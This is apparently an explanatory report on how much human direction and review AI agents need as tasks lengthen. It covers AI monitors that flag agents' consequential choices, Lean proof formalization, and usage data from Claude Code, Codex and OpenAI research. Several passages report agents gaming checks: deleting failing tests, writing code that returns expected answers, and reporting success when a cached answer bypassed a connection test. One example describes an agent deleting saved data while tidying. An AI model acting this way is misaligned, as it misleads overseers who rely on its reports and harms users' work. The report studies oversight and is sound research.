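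Some of the proposed remedies take up human time. One is for reviewers to regularly do some of the work without AI. If they spend one day in five on this, they have 20% less time for directing agents and must get 25% more work from each remaining hour to compensate. Another is to plant known errors in the agent's work and see whether the reviewer finds them. This also gives an estimate of q, the chance that a check finds an error, but the estimate may be too high because real errors can be harder to spot than planted ones.

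### Monitors that look for hidden choices

Reviewers would need less time if another AI system could read the record and point out the choices they should look at. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* describes this change in supervision as a move from commands to "attention allocation". Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench, a test for such monitors, from software projects and real programming sessions.

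They count a choice as consequential if it breaks an explicit instruction, changes what the task means, risks a lot of rework or would probably change the user's mind if they knew about it. They also include less risky choices that affect things like cost, quality or compatibility. An agent makes a consequential choice if, while tidying up, it deletes saved data the user wanted to keep. Routine steps such as opening a file don't count.

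The test has three parts with 100 examples each. For the first, Sun and colleagues deleted four or five requirements from the description of a finished program, and the monitor had to work out which of the program's behaviours the description no longer covered. For the second, they changed five behaviours in each program so that it no longer matched its description but still passed its existing tests. The third part uses sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent did. The monitor saw only what came before the objection and had to identify the choice that caused it.

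The table shows how many of these items three of the monitors found, as scored by one of the two AI judges. For the second part, it counts the changes that a monitor located in the code.

| What the monitor had to find | Total | GPT-5.6 Luna | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours missing from the description | 484 | 122 | 226 | 211 |
| Behaviours that contradict the description | 500 | 279 | 361 | 389 |
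| Choices that users later objected to | 100 | 41 | 43 | 45 |

The other judge was stricter about the real sessions and credited the monitors with only 34 or 35 of the 100 choices. The monitors also had an advantage that a reviewer would lack, because their instructions specified that each altered program contained exactly five changes and each session one important choice.

The monitors achieved these results with help from a program that groups related actions and links each one to its place in the code or the record. With it, the average score of all eight monitors for locating altered behaviour rose from 0.41 to 0.56 out of 1, but their average for identifying the choice in real sessions rose only from 0.42 to 0.47. In every real session where one of the three monitors in the table failed, it had received the relevant events.

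Longer records made the job harder. Without the extra program, the same three monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions but only 42% of the longest third. With the program, they did so in 53% of the longest third.

False alarms also take up a reviewer's time. A separate test measured how often the monitors flagged sessions with and without anything worth raising. With the evidence organized, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the sessions that contained something worth raising and 16% of those that did not. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84%. If ten sessions out of a hundred contained a choice that the user should see, GLM-5.3 would raise about 20 alerts, of which five would be justified, and miss nearly half of the ten. Luna would find nine but raise 85 alerts, saving the reviewer little time compared with checking every session.

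Sun and colleagues did not time people using the monitors. A link to the right line of the record presumably helps a reviewer judge a choice faster, but to find choices the monitor missed, the reviewer still has to read the rest of the record.

### Checking by machine

People can avoid reading most of a result if a machine can check it reliably. The clearest examples come from mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs with every step explicit, so a computer can check each one. Mathematicians normally skip obvious steps, and converting an ordinary proof into this form, called formalization, used to take years.

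In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. According to Anthropic, the agents proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of Lean code. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to finish.

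A reviewer can know that a theorem follows without reading all of its machine-checked proof. A false intermediate theorem cannot have a valid proof, and a true but irrelevant one does not help to prove the final theorem. The reviewer still has to check the statement of the final theorem, the assumptions behind the proof and the reliability of the software that checks it.

The agents did review one another's intermediate statements, because trying to prove a false one wastes machine time. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false statement that one agent approved on the last day, and to which another agent found a counterexample before work on a proof began. Without the second review, the agents might have lost hours of work, but Lean would still have rejected any proof of the statement.

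The second project was larger. Finite groups are a mathematical way of describing symmetry, and the classification of finite simple groups lists the basic groups from which all others are built. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced that the company's engineers and mathematicians had directed dozens of agents for 24 days to formalize the classification, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean.

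### How much direction the two projects took

A small team started the Fermat's Last Theorem run, and the only mathematics people wrote for it was a one-line statement of the goal. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who set out to test whether Claude could make progress on the theorem, gave occasional instructions about priorities, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". People also sometimes encouraged the agents.

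Anthropic does not give the number of human hours. If one person directed the run for eight hours a day on all 11 days, the total was 88 hours, which is probably too high. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* notes that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, holds a five-year grant for the same job. At 1,800 hours a year, that is 9,000 hours of one person's work. On these rough figures, each human hour spent on the run produced about 100 hours of work.

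This leaves out a lot of preparation. The agents followed a published proof and adapted 106 files from earlier human projects. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's research group at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the lab behind the platform, describes it as a tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs, which people and agents can work on in parallel. People spent time building the platform, but they can reuse it for other theorems.

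The classification took more people. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin et al.) lists 31 contributors, four of them core contributors, and the agents started from a plan of the whole proof. If all 31 people had worked eight hours a day throughout, they would have spent about 6,000 hours. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that it had earlier taken 15 people six years to formalize the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification. At 1,800 hours a year each, that is 162,000 hours, or 27 times as many for a fraction of the proof. Probably neither group worked full time, so the comparison is rough.

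One reason to involve experts was that the published proof contained mistakes. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, the agents found 34 major logical discrepancies. The most serious was a false claim in a 1986 argument. Axiom worked with two specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and then got around the claim with a new theorem. A separate project at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which had formalized four theorems from the classification by August 2026, also relies on people for such problems. According to 韩, the project's system pauses at anything doubtful and passes the question to a person.

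### What people still have to check

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to decide whether it is the statement they wanted. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement fits on one line and a program confirmed that it matched the version in Mathlib, the standard library of Lean proofs. The classification of finite simple groups takes longer to check because its statement needs definitions for several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. If a definition is wrong, Lean could accept a valid proof of a different theorem. The time this check takes depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, not on the length of the proof.

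People also have to trust the checking software. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) revealed a bug that let Lean accept a bogus, screenshot-length proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed it. Anthropic also ran its much longer proof through two external checkers, which makes a single bug less likely to go unnoticed. Experts have to spend time finding and fixing bugs in the checker, but each fix benefits every later proof.

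A correct result may still need human attention. When Claude found a new result while working on the Riemann zeta function, a central object in the study of prime numbers, two Anthropic mathematicians studied how it related to earlier work, while another staff member worked with Claude on a Lean version. Lean does not check whether a theorem is new or interesting, or whether other people can use the code. Anthropic notes that most of the Fermat proof is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept, so someone who wanted to add it to the library would have much more to review.

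### Why software tests are weaker

Software tests also let a machine do the checking, but they usually cover only selected cases. All 500 altered behaviours in AgentMonBench passed the programs' existing tests. This shows how much can be wrong with a program that passes its tests, but not how often tests miss real mistakes, because Sun and colleagues chose changes that would pass.

A test can also check the wrong thing. In another of their cases, an agent had to make a program send fewer requests to an online service and then confirm that the connection still worked. All four checks passed and the agent reported success, but the program had reused a stored answer and never contacted the service. A reviewer who saw only the four passes would have believed that the connection worked.

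Coding agents also sometimes delete failing tests or write programs that simply return the expected answers (Gorman, 2026, *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*). People can check the tests by mutation testing, which means deliberately putting small faults into a program to see whether the tests detect them. Gorman, who trains software developers, writes that mutation testing of code from long unsupervised runs usually reveals a high chance that the program is broken without its owners realizing.

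Gorman also claims there is no corroborated evidence of reliable long unsupervised runs. The Fermat proof, which Anthropic had published the month before, is a strong counterexample. It avoided the problems he describes because the agents could not pass the check by changing the question, and Lean checked every step instead of a sample. For ordinary software, people can get part of this protection by keeping the acceptance tests where the agents cannot edit them.

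### Where review time can stay flat

Review time can stay the same as tasks get longer if a person can write down what would make the result acceptable, this description does not grow with the task, and a machine can check the whole result against it. The person must also be willing to use the result without understanding how it works. The table applies these conditions to four kinds of task.

| Task | What a machine can check | What a person still has to judge | Review time as the task grows |
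|---|---|---|---|
| Formalizing a known theorem | Every step of the proof | Whether the statement is the right one | Flat |
| Making an existing program faster | Its speed, and whether its outputs match the old ones | Whether the tests cover the important uses | Nearly flat |
| Building a new app | The behaviour that someone has specified | Whether each feature does what users need | Grows with the number of features |
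| Planning a company's strategy | Arithmetic and the sources of figures | Assumptions, rejected options and the recommendation | Grows with the number of choices |

Work per human hour can differ greatly between tasks whose review time is fixed and tasks whose review time grows with their length. Suppose it takes 30 minutes to check a theorem's statement and the assumptions behind its proof, however long the proof took. Leaving aside the time spent giving the instruction, a 40-hour proof gives 80 hours of work per human hour and a 4,000-hour proof gives 8,000. Now suppose a strategy contains one important choice for every two hours of task length, and each takes ten minutes to judge. Reviewing a 40-hour strategy takes 200 minutes, which gives 12 hours of work per human hour, and the ratio is the same for a 4,000-hour strategy. Liang's assumption that checking time grows in proportion to the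 number of decisions fits the strategy but not the proof.

Strategy is hard to test because the results may take years, and nobody finds out what would have happened under another plan. With design, people may not know what they want until they see a version of it. Research judgement is also hard to test, because an experiment can run perfectly and still answer a question that wasn't worth asking. METR's researchers found that none of the systems' designs for new AI tests was useful, but they had to examine the designs themselves to find out.

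A reviewer can keep the time spent checking choices constant, however long the task was, by looking at only the ten most important ones. The other choices go unreviewed, and someone or something has to pick the right ten. The monitors that Sun and colleagues examined in detail found fewer than half of the choices that users later objected to, so for now this approach saves time but increases risk.

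Dividing the work by how much judgement it needs can also help. Deciding which customers a new product is for, and what it should do for them, takes judgement, so a person can delegate this as several short tasks and review each one. Once they have settled those questions and written tests based on the answers, they can delegate the programming as one long task and leave most of the checking to a machine.

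## How much machine work people direct in practice

Most work that people give AI agents still comes in short pieces. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the typical stretch of work between one human input and the next lasts less than a minute. At the other extreme, agents in OpenAI's research organization run for three times as many hours as the people there work. These figures come from the companies that sell the agents, since few others can see the records. No published record gives both the task length, T, and the human time, h, for the same delegations, so T/h has to be estimated from running times, counts of interruptions and estimates of how long the tasks would have taken a person.

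### Short turns and a few long ones

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) divides Claude Code use into turns. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds in late 2025 and early 2026, and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Only the longest turns changed much. The 99.9th percentile, a length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat.

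These figures measure how long Claude ran, and the tasks would probably have taken a person longer. If Claude works ten times as fast as a person, as in the earlier examples, it does seven and a half minutes of human work in a 45-second turn and seven and a half hours in a 45-minute turn. Turns can get shorter while tasks get longer, because newer models may work faster and an agent can split a job among subagents, which are helper agents it starts. A delegated task may also take several turns if Claude stops to ask a question.

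The median may have stayed steady despite a change among established users, because the number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and newcomers give it less freedom. The longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. Anthropic takes this as a sign that growing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements all contributed. It concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

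To support this, Anthropic contrasts the longest turns, about 42 minutes, with METR's 50% horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. But it warns that the two are not directly comparable, and the gap could easily disappear. If the model works at ten times human speed, 42 minutes of running time equals seven hours of human work, which is longer than the horizon.

The records of Anthropic's staff are better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If each session also included one instruction and one final check, people made 7.4 decisions per session in August and 5.3 in December. If the amount of work per session stayed the same, work per decision rose by 40%. However, the two trends may concern different tasks, because the success rate covers only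 the hardest ones, while interventions are averaged over all sessions. Claude itself judged which tasks were hard and whether they had succeeded.

In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic reported that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Users may spend some of those hours waiting, so the figure is not a measure of h.

### From approving to interrupting

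By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve every action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used the tool around ten times. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each step in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt later, while experienced users let Claude work and intervene when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

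Automatic approval removes many decisions but saves little time. Suppose a task takes 60 actions, and the user spends five seconds approving each one and 30 minutes on the instruction and final check. Automatic approval cuts the number of decisions from 62 to two, so work per decision rises 31-fold. Human time only falls from 35 minutes to 30, so work per human hour rises by about 17%. A user who then watches the screen in case they need to interrupt saves no time, and the interruption rate doesn't measure how long they watched between interruptions.

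Anthropic found a similar pattern among customers who build their own agents on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps. Both percentages are upper limits because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

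A user who stops approving every action can still approve the irreversible ones. In a sample of almost a million actions by these customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, for example emailing a customer. Nearly half of the sample was software work, where people can usually restore an earlier version, so the share may be higher in other fields.

### Why agents stop to ask

Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification. In about 500,000 Claude Code sessions, it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for its own stops and for people's interruptions, and the table lists the most common.

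| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic information | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
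| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About a third of Claude's stops were to get test results, diagnostic information or access. People can prevent many of these stops by granting access beforehand and letting the agent run the tests itself. Nearly half were to offer a choice of approaches or clarify a request, and many of these probably involved what Liang calls novelty, the decisions that a system cannot infer.

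The counts don't measure whether Claude's questions were good. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask about things it doesn't need to know, which fits the poor results of AI systems on HiL-Bench. The most common reason people interrupted Claude was to supply context or corrections, so it had often kept working without something it needed.

### The length of the tasks people request

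OpenAI has estimated how long an experienced person would need to do the tasks users give Codex, its coding agent, which people also use for documents and data analysis. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of individual users who had made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first months of 2026. By May, that share had reached 25.6%, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), while 70.2% had made a request estimated at more than an hour and 80.6% had made one estimated at more than half an hour.

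An AI system estimated these lengths from the transcripts, and OpenAI treats them as a guide to the direction of change. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that the sample was 0.1% of individual users, drawn from those who let OpenAI train on their queries.

The percentages count people, however, and one long request is enough for a person to be counted. Someone who sent Codex 200 requests in a month, one for a day's work and the rest for five minutes' work each, belongs to the 25.6%. The figures are therefore compatible with a median turn of 45 seconds. They show that many Codex users have tried a long delegation, but not how many of those delegations succeeded. Fewer than 1% of the individuals who used either ChatGPT or Codex in a four-week period used Codex, compared with 17.3% of people with business accounts and almost everyone at OpenAI.

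Johnston and colleagues also found that 26.6% of users had used "skills", which are saved instructions that people can reuse for a complex job.

### More agents at once

Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users had three or more agents running at once at some point each week. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that over 60% ran at least two tasks at once at some point in the day, up from less than half in mid-April. Many people who overlap tasks therefore seem to stop at two, while most of the experienced developers Long and colleagues studied ran three.

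By June 2026, the top 1% of daily Codex users at OpenAI regularly ran agents for a combined total of more than 60 hours a day. One agent can run for at most 24 hours a day, so longer tasks alone could not have produced this total. These users must also have run agents in parallel, averaging at least two and a half at a time around the clock, or seven or eight if all the work fell within an eight-hour day.

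OpenAI gives a similar figure for its whole research organization. Its report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that in mid-August 2026, agents there did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure into 24.8 agent-hours per human workday and notes that it includes subagents and agents running in parallel.

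This ratio differs from T/h because a slow agent adds more hours to it than a fast one that does the same job, and because the human side includes all working time, whether or not people spent it on agents. Each hour of directing would have kept agents running for 12.4 hours if researchers spent a quarter of their workday directing them, or 6.2 hours if they spent half.

The table shows four ways a person can reach 24.8 agent-hours a day, using long tasks, short tasks or subagents. It assumes two human decisions per delegation.

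| Running time of each delegation | Agents working on it | Delegations a day | Human decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 | 149 | 298 |
| 50 minutes | 1 | 30 | 60 |
| 8 hours | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2.5 hours | 10 | 1 | 2 |

The first is hardly possible, since it leaves the person just over three minutes for each task. The last requires the fewest decisions, even though the run is much shorter than eight hours, because one instruction sets ten agents to work. It still counts as a long task for the purposes of the throughput cap, provided the ten agents do useful parts of one large job rather than repeat each other's work.

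The speed of the increase suggests that longer tasks were only part of the cause. Agent running time went from less than human working time at the end of May to 3.1 times as much in mid-August, at least tripling in two and a half months. METR's horizons, at one doubling every 3.6 months, would grow by a factor of about 1.6 in that time. If researchers lengthened their tasks at the same rate and the agents' speed stayed the same, the remaining factor of 1.9 would have come from running more agents at once or using them for more of the day. Nobody has published the run lengths needed to check this.

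Spending has risen even faster. The median OpenAI researcher's agent use was worth more than $600 a day at list prices in mid-August. By October the figure was $2,400, and at the 90th percentile it was $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Emberson's findings in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, are consistent with this. But the value of agent use can rise without people delegating more work. OpenAI itself mentions two other factors, moves to more expensive models and changes in how the models behave.

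### How often long tasks need help

OpenAI reported in September that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours. The count excludes tasks whose outcome was unclear. Success on these tasks therefore usually took more than an instruction and a final check.

In November OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report, which uses a revised method to estimate how many tasks agents finish without intervention. The table shows figures from EconoTimes and a rough estimate of how much unaided work one instruction produces on average. The estimate uses the midpoints of the ranges, three and six hours.

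| Task length | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 | Unaided work per instruction, March | Unaided work per instruction, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 0.7 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 0.8 hours | 2.1 hours |

Doubling the task length raises the average unaided work per instruction only if the success rate drops by less than half. In March it dropped by almost half, so the longer tasks yielded 13% more unaided work per instruction. By October they yielded 52% more. Someone who wanted to give an instruction and then leave the agent alone therefore had little reason to choose the longer tasks in March, but a fairly good reason by October.

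The calculation gives no credit for tasks that needed help, although answering one three-minute question takes little of a person's time compared with a six-hour task. The success rates also depend on an AI system's estimate of how long each task would take a person. If those estimates are as rough as the ones METR's experts made, many tasks are in the wrong row, and the real difference in success rates between three-hour and six-hour tasks is larger than the table suggests.

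In October, unaided agents succeeded about half the time on tasks that were somewhat under three hours long. This is far shorter than the week-long tasks GPT-6 Astra can manage among METR's checkable tasks, where a week means a working week. A researcher's request, unlike METR's instructions, may leave out information that the agent then has to ask for.

The kind of work affected success rates more than its length did. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models for users. The gap was 54 percentage points, compared with 11 between the two task lengths in October. Monitoring tasks may also have been shorter, which would explain some of the larger gap.

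### What people choose to delegate

People choose which tasks to give to agents, so the success rate can rise without the agents becoming more capable. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegated between March and October. Suppose every delegation in March had been for serving code, where the success rate was 25%, and that by October two in five were for monitoring, where it was 79%. The overall rate would have risen to 47% even if the agents had not improved, about the same increase as OpenAI found for two-to-four-hour tasks.

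OpenAI's September report shows notable growth between January and August in the use of agents for monitoring runs and for technical help. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. If the researchers were asking agents instead, delegation also saved time for the colleagues who used to answer their questions. The value of h for the person delegating does not include that saving.

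People's choice of tasks can also hide improvement, because they may give better agents harder problems that would take a person just as long. The success rate then rises less than it would have on the old problems. METR avoids this by giving every system the same tasks. Its rising horizons are good evidence that ability improved over this period, but we can't tell from them how much of OpenAI's increase came from that improvement.

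People have mostly kept the planning for themselves. High-level planning makes up very little of the text that OpenAI's research agents produce. Claude leads only about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026).

*Atria Dawn* (2026), a paper on a Chinese language model built for research and engineering, describes how people and agents divided the work of developing the model, based on the agents' logs and 769 task records from 56 participants. Agents often proposed the methods and carried out the revisions, while people made most of the final decisions. Similarly, in Claude Code, Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice of approaches.

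The paper argues that experienced researchers are still better at ruling out unpromising ideas before anyone spends resources on them. In that kind of work, an agent that proposes more methods also gives people more options to choose from.

The participants also judged that about a third of the completed tasks would have been infeasible without AI, given the same scope and resources. These are opinions about their own project, and they cover only finished tasks. If they are right, T for those tasks measures work that nobody would otherwise have done, so it cannot be counted as human time saved.

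## Whether longer tasks yield more finished work per human hour

OpenAI's agents run for about three times as many hours as its researchers work, but an agent can run all day without producing anything people use. T/h has a related weakness, because it counts a result as the hours a skilled person would have needed to produce it, whether or not anyone wanted it. Finished work per human hour is a stricter measure, which counts only the results people accept and use and divides them by all the human time they took, including colleagues' review time.

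In *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated employees supervising AI agents, with AI systems playing both roles. Some employees kept asking for more work, while others tried to get a correct result with as few tokens as possible. On repairs to real programs, the persistent employees got 48.8% right and the economical ones 48.2%, but the persistent ones used more than twice as many tokens. They did clearly better only on the hard repairs, which would take a person longest, getting 39.8% right against 25%. In this simulation, extra machine work was mostly wasted on shorter tasks but useful on long ones. No people took part, so the simulation doesn't measure how much human time either approach takes.

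### One task and eight human hours

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from 30 November, counted human time. Each participant had eight hours of active time to make the same script run faster. The script fine-tunes an AI model, meaning it trains an existing model further on new examples. METR randomly assigned each participant to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, or to Opus 4.6, which is four months older.

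People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours on the same task, so work per human hour rose by about 80%. People were randomly assigned to a model, which makes this result more convincing than a comparison of people who chose their own, because those who choose the newest model may be more skilled or may save it for their hardest problems.

The speed-up applies to reaching one level of performance. People with Fable 5 didn't necessarily end up with a script 1.8 times as fast, since each further improvement to a program is usually harder to find. Everyone used an AI system, so the figure compares two models rather than comparing delegation with working by hand.

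The pilot also covered only one task, which suits agents unusually well. An agent can time a script itself and keep trying changes without asking anyone, whereas a research plan needs a person to judge it. METR describes notes like this one as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its research posts.

### A game with 200-hour agents

To explore how agents capable of much longer tasks would affect METR's own work, Kwa (2026) ran a two-hour tabletop exercise with a manager and two researchers. They played themselves, with their current priorities, but pretended to have agents with a 50% time horizon of about 200 hours. In the scenario, everyone outside METR still had the technology of February 2026, when the longest horizon was about 12 hours.

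Each turn represented half a day and took 15 minutes, five for a team meeting and ten for the work. The players filled in a spreadsheet with what they and their agents did each hour, and got through two simulated days. On tasks that a machine could check, the agents' 80% horizon was 40 hours. On tasks that were harder to check, Kwa decided how well the agents did.

Most players guessed that they had done three to five times as much as they could have with the real agents of the time. Kwa used the lower guess for a rough estimate of how output depends on the horizon, H. The imaginary horizon was 17 times the real one, so

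$$\text{speed-up} \propto H^{0.39}, \qquad 0.39 \approx \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 17}$$

Doubling the horizon would then multiply output by 2^0.39, or about 1.3. Doubling output would require the horizon to grow about sixfold, which would take a little over nine months if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months.

This is a guess from a game played with imaginary agents. Kwa warns that the players may have overestimated how much they would get done, and that the answer would differ between teams. The players' upper guess of five gives an exponent of 0.57, so each doubling of the horizon would multiply output by about 1.5. The imaginary agents were also faster than real ones, which may account for some of the gain.

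A single comparison also doesn't show that output follows a power of the horizon. If people still have to do a fixed part of the research, output levels off, as in Amdahl's law, and each doubling of the horizon adds less than the one before. An exponent below 1 is at least plausible, because the best interval between checks grows only with the square root of the horizon.

METR's pilot allows a crude comparison with Kwa's exponent. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they grew about 2.2-fold in the four months between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, and the exponent would predict a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The pilot's speed-up was higher, at 1.8 times, as one might expect for a task whose score an agent can measure.

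### What the players ran out of

The players had no time to develop ideas, because the agents could build each one as soon as somebody thought of it. People spent their time understanding the results when a task was well within the agents' ability, and checking the work when it was near the limit. On the second day, one researcher was fully occupied with trying to understand what his colleagues' agents had built.

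The agents could do perhaps 200 hours of human work overnight, but only on suitable tasks, such as improving a well-defined score. The players therefore had to arrange their projects so that such a task was ready by evening, though a project may not contain one every night.

Kwa expects waiting to take up most of the time in future projects. In one project he sketches, the agents work for about eight hours, but the project takes 42 days because it has to wait for experiments, for contractors to check a sample of tasks, for access to an unreleased model and for several rounds of review. Delegating a longer task doesn't shorten any of these waits. People could run several projects at once, but Kwa thinks the burden of switching between them would eventually outweigh the benefit, and people would then spend the extra time improving each project.

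Tom Cunningham, one of the players, thought agents could ease these bottlenecks by predicting a reviewer's comments or the results of a survey, so that the researcher could improve the work before sending it out. Cunningham also compared the player's role to a senior scientist's, which is mostly reviewing other people's work. Such scientists often have no time to follow detailed arguments, and their labs can produce superficial papers as a result. Cunningham was less worried about this with agents, because checking their work can take little effort.

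### Twice as many changes to review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and merging it adds the change to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

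The company reached its target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI tools, then kept rising with experience and doubled after about nine months. With strict controls for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the estimated increase was 50%.

The additional pull requests were larger, and more of them added features or fixed bugs, so developers had not just split the same work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase, so a developer whose output doubled produced at least about 1.7 times as much per day worked.

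But these figures leave out the reviewers, each of whom had to deal with about twice as many pull requests. Suppose a change used to take its author four hours and a reviewer half an hour. If AI halves the author's time and review takes as long as before, the total falls from 4.5 hours to 2.5, so the company gets 1.8 times as much work per human hour instead of twice as much. If AI cuts the author's time to half an hour, the author's own output rises eightfold, but the company's output per human hour rises only 4.5-fold, because review now takes half of the human time.

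Within months of the announcement, the company's automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed or repaired did not rise. This suggests that quality did not fall, although the measure misses faults that nobody found.

He and his colleagues think this company's gains are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. The company placed no limit on AI spending, and its staff were keen to experiment. The gains were largest in newer code and barely present in the oldest. The developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and they knew which number management was tracking, so the exact size of AI's effect is uncertain.

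### From code to software that people use

Merging a change doesn't yet give users anything. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gains beyond merging, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Autocomplete, which suggests the next piece of code as someone types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones.

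Finished software increased far less. MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works, reports increases of 50% in projects and 30% in releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. At zero, more AI would be useless without more human effort, just as more trucks are useless without more drivers.

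A standard formula in economics helps to show what 0.25 means. Suppose output depends equally on the amount of coding and on human effort, and only the amount of coding changes. If x is the new amount of coding divided by the old, output changes by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{x^{-3} + 1}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where the −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. A 180% increase in coding makes x equal to 2.8 and raises output by 24%, not far from the 30% increase in releases. Even unlimited coding would raise output by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption made for this illustration, and the ceiling would be higher if coding counted for more.

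If this explanation is right, delegating longer coding tasks will help little as long as people do everything that comes after the coding. A longer task would help more if it also covered testing, documentation and preparation for release. Some of the gap may also be temporary, because developers may not yet have released the projects they started with the newest tools.

### Work that falls short of the standard

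Even the strongest models may not produce work that an employer would accept. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six of them real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

A result below that standard can still save time if a person can repair it quickly. An eight-hour task that takes half an hour to explain and check gives 16 hours of work per human hour, but only 3.2 if the person also spends two hours on repairs. If repairs always take a quarter of the task length, the ratio stays below four, so longer tasks would not help much.

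### Faster progress at Anthropic

Despite these bottlenecks, a whole organization may still speed up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was accelerating research and development at Anthropic. METR looked at the performance of released and unreleased models, computing, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

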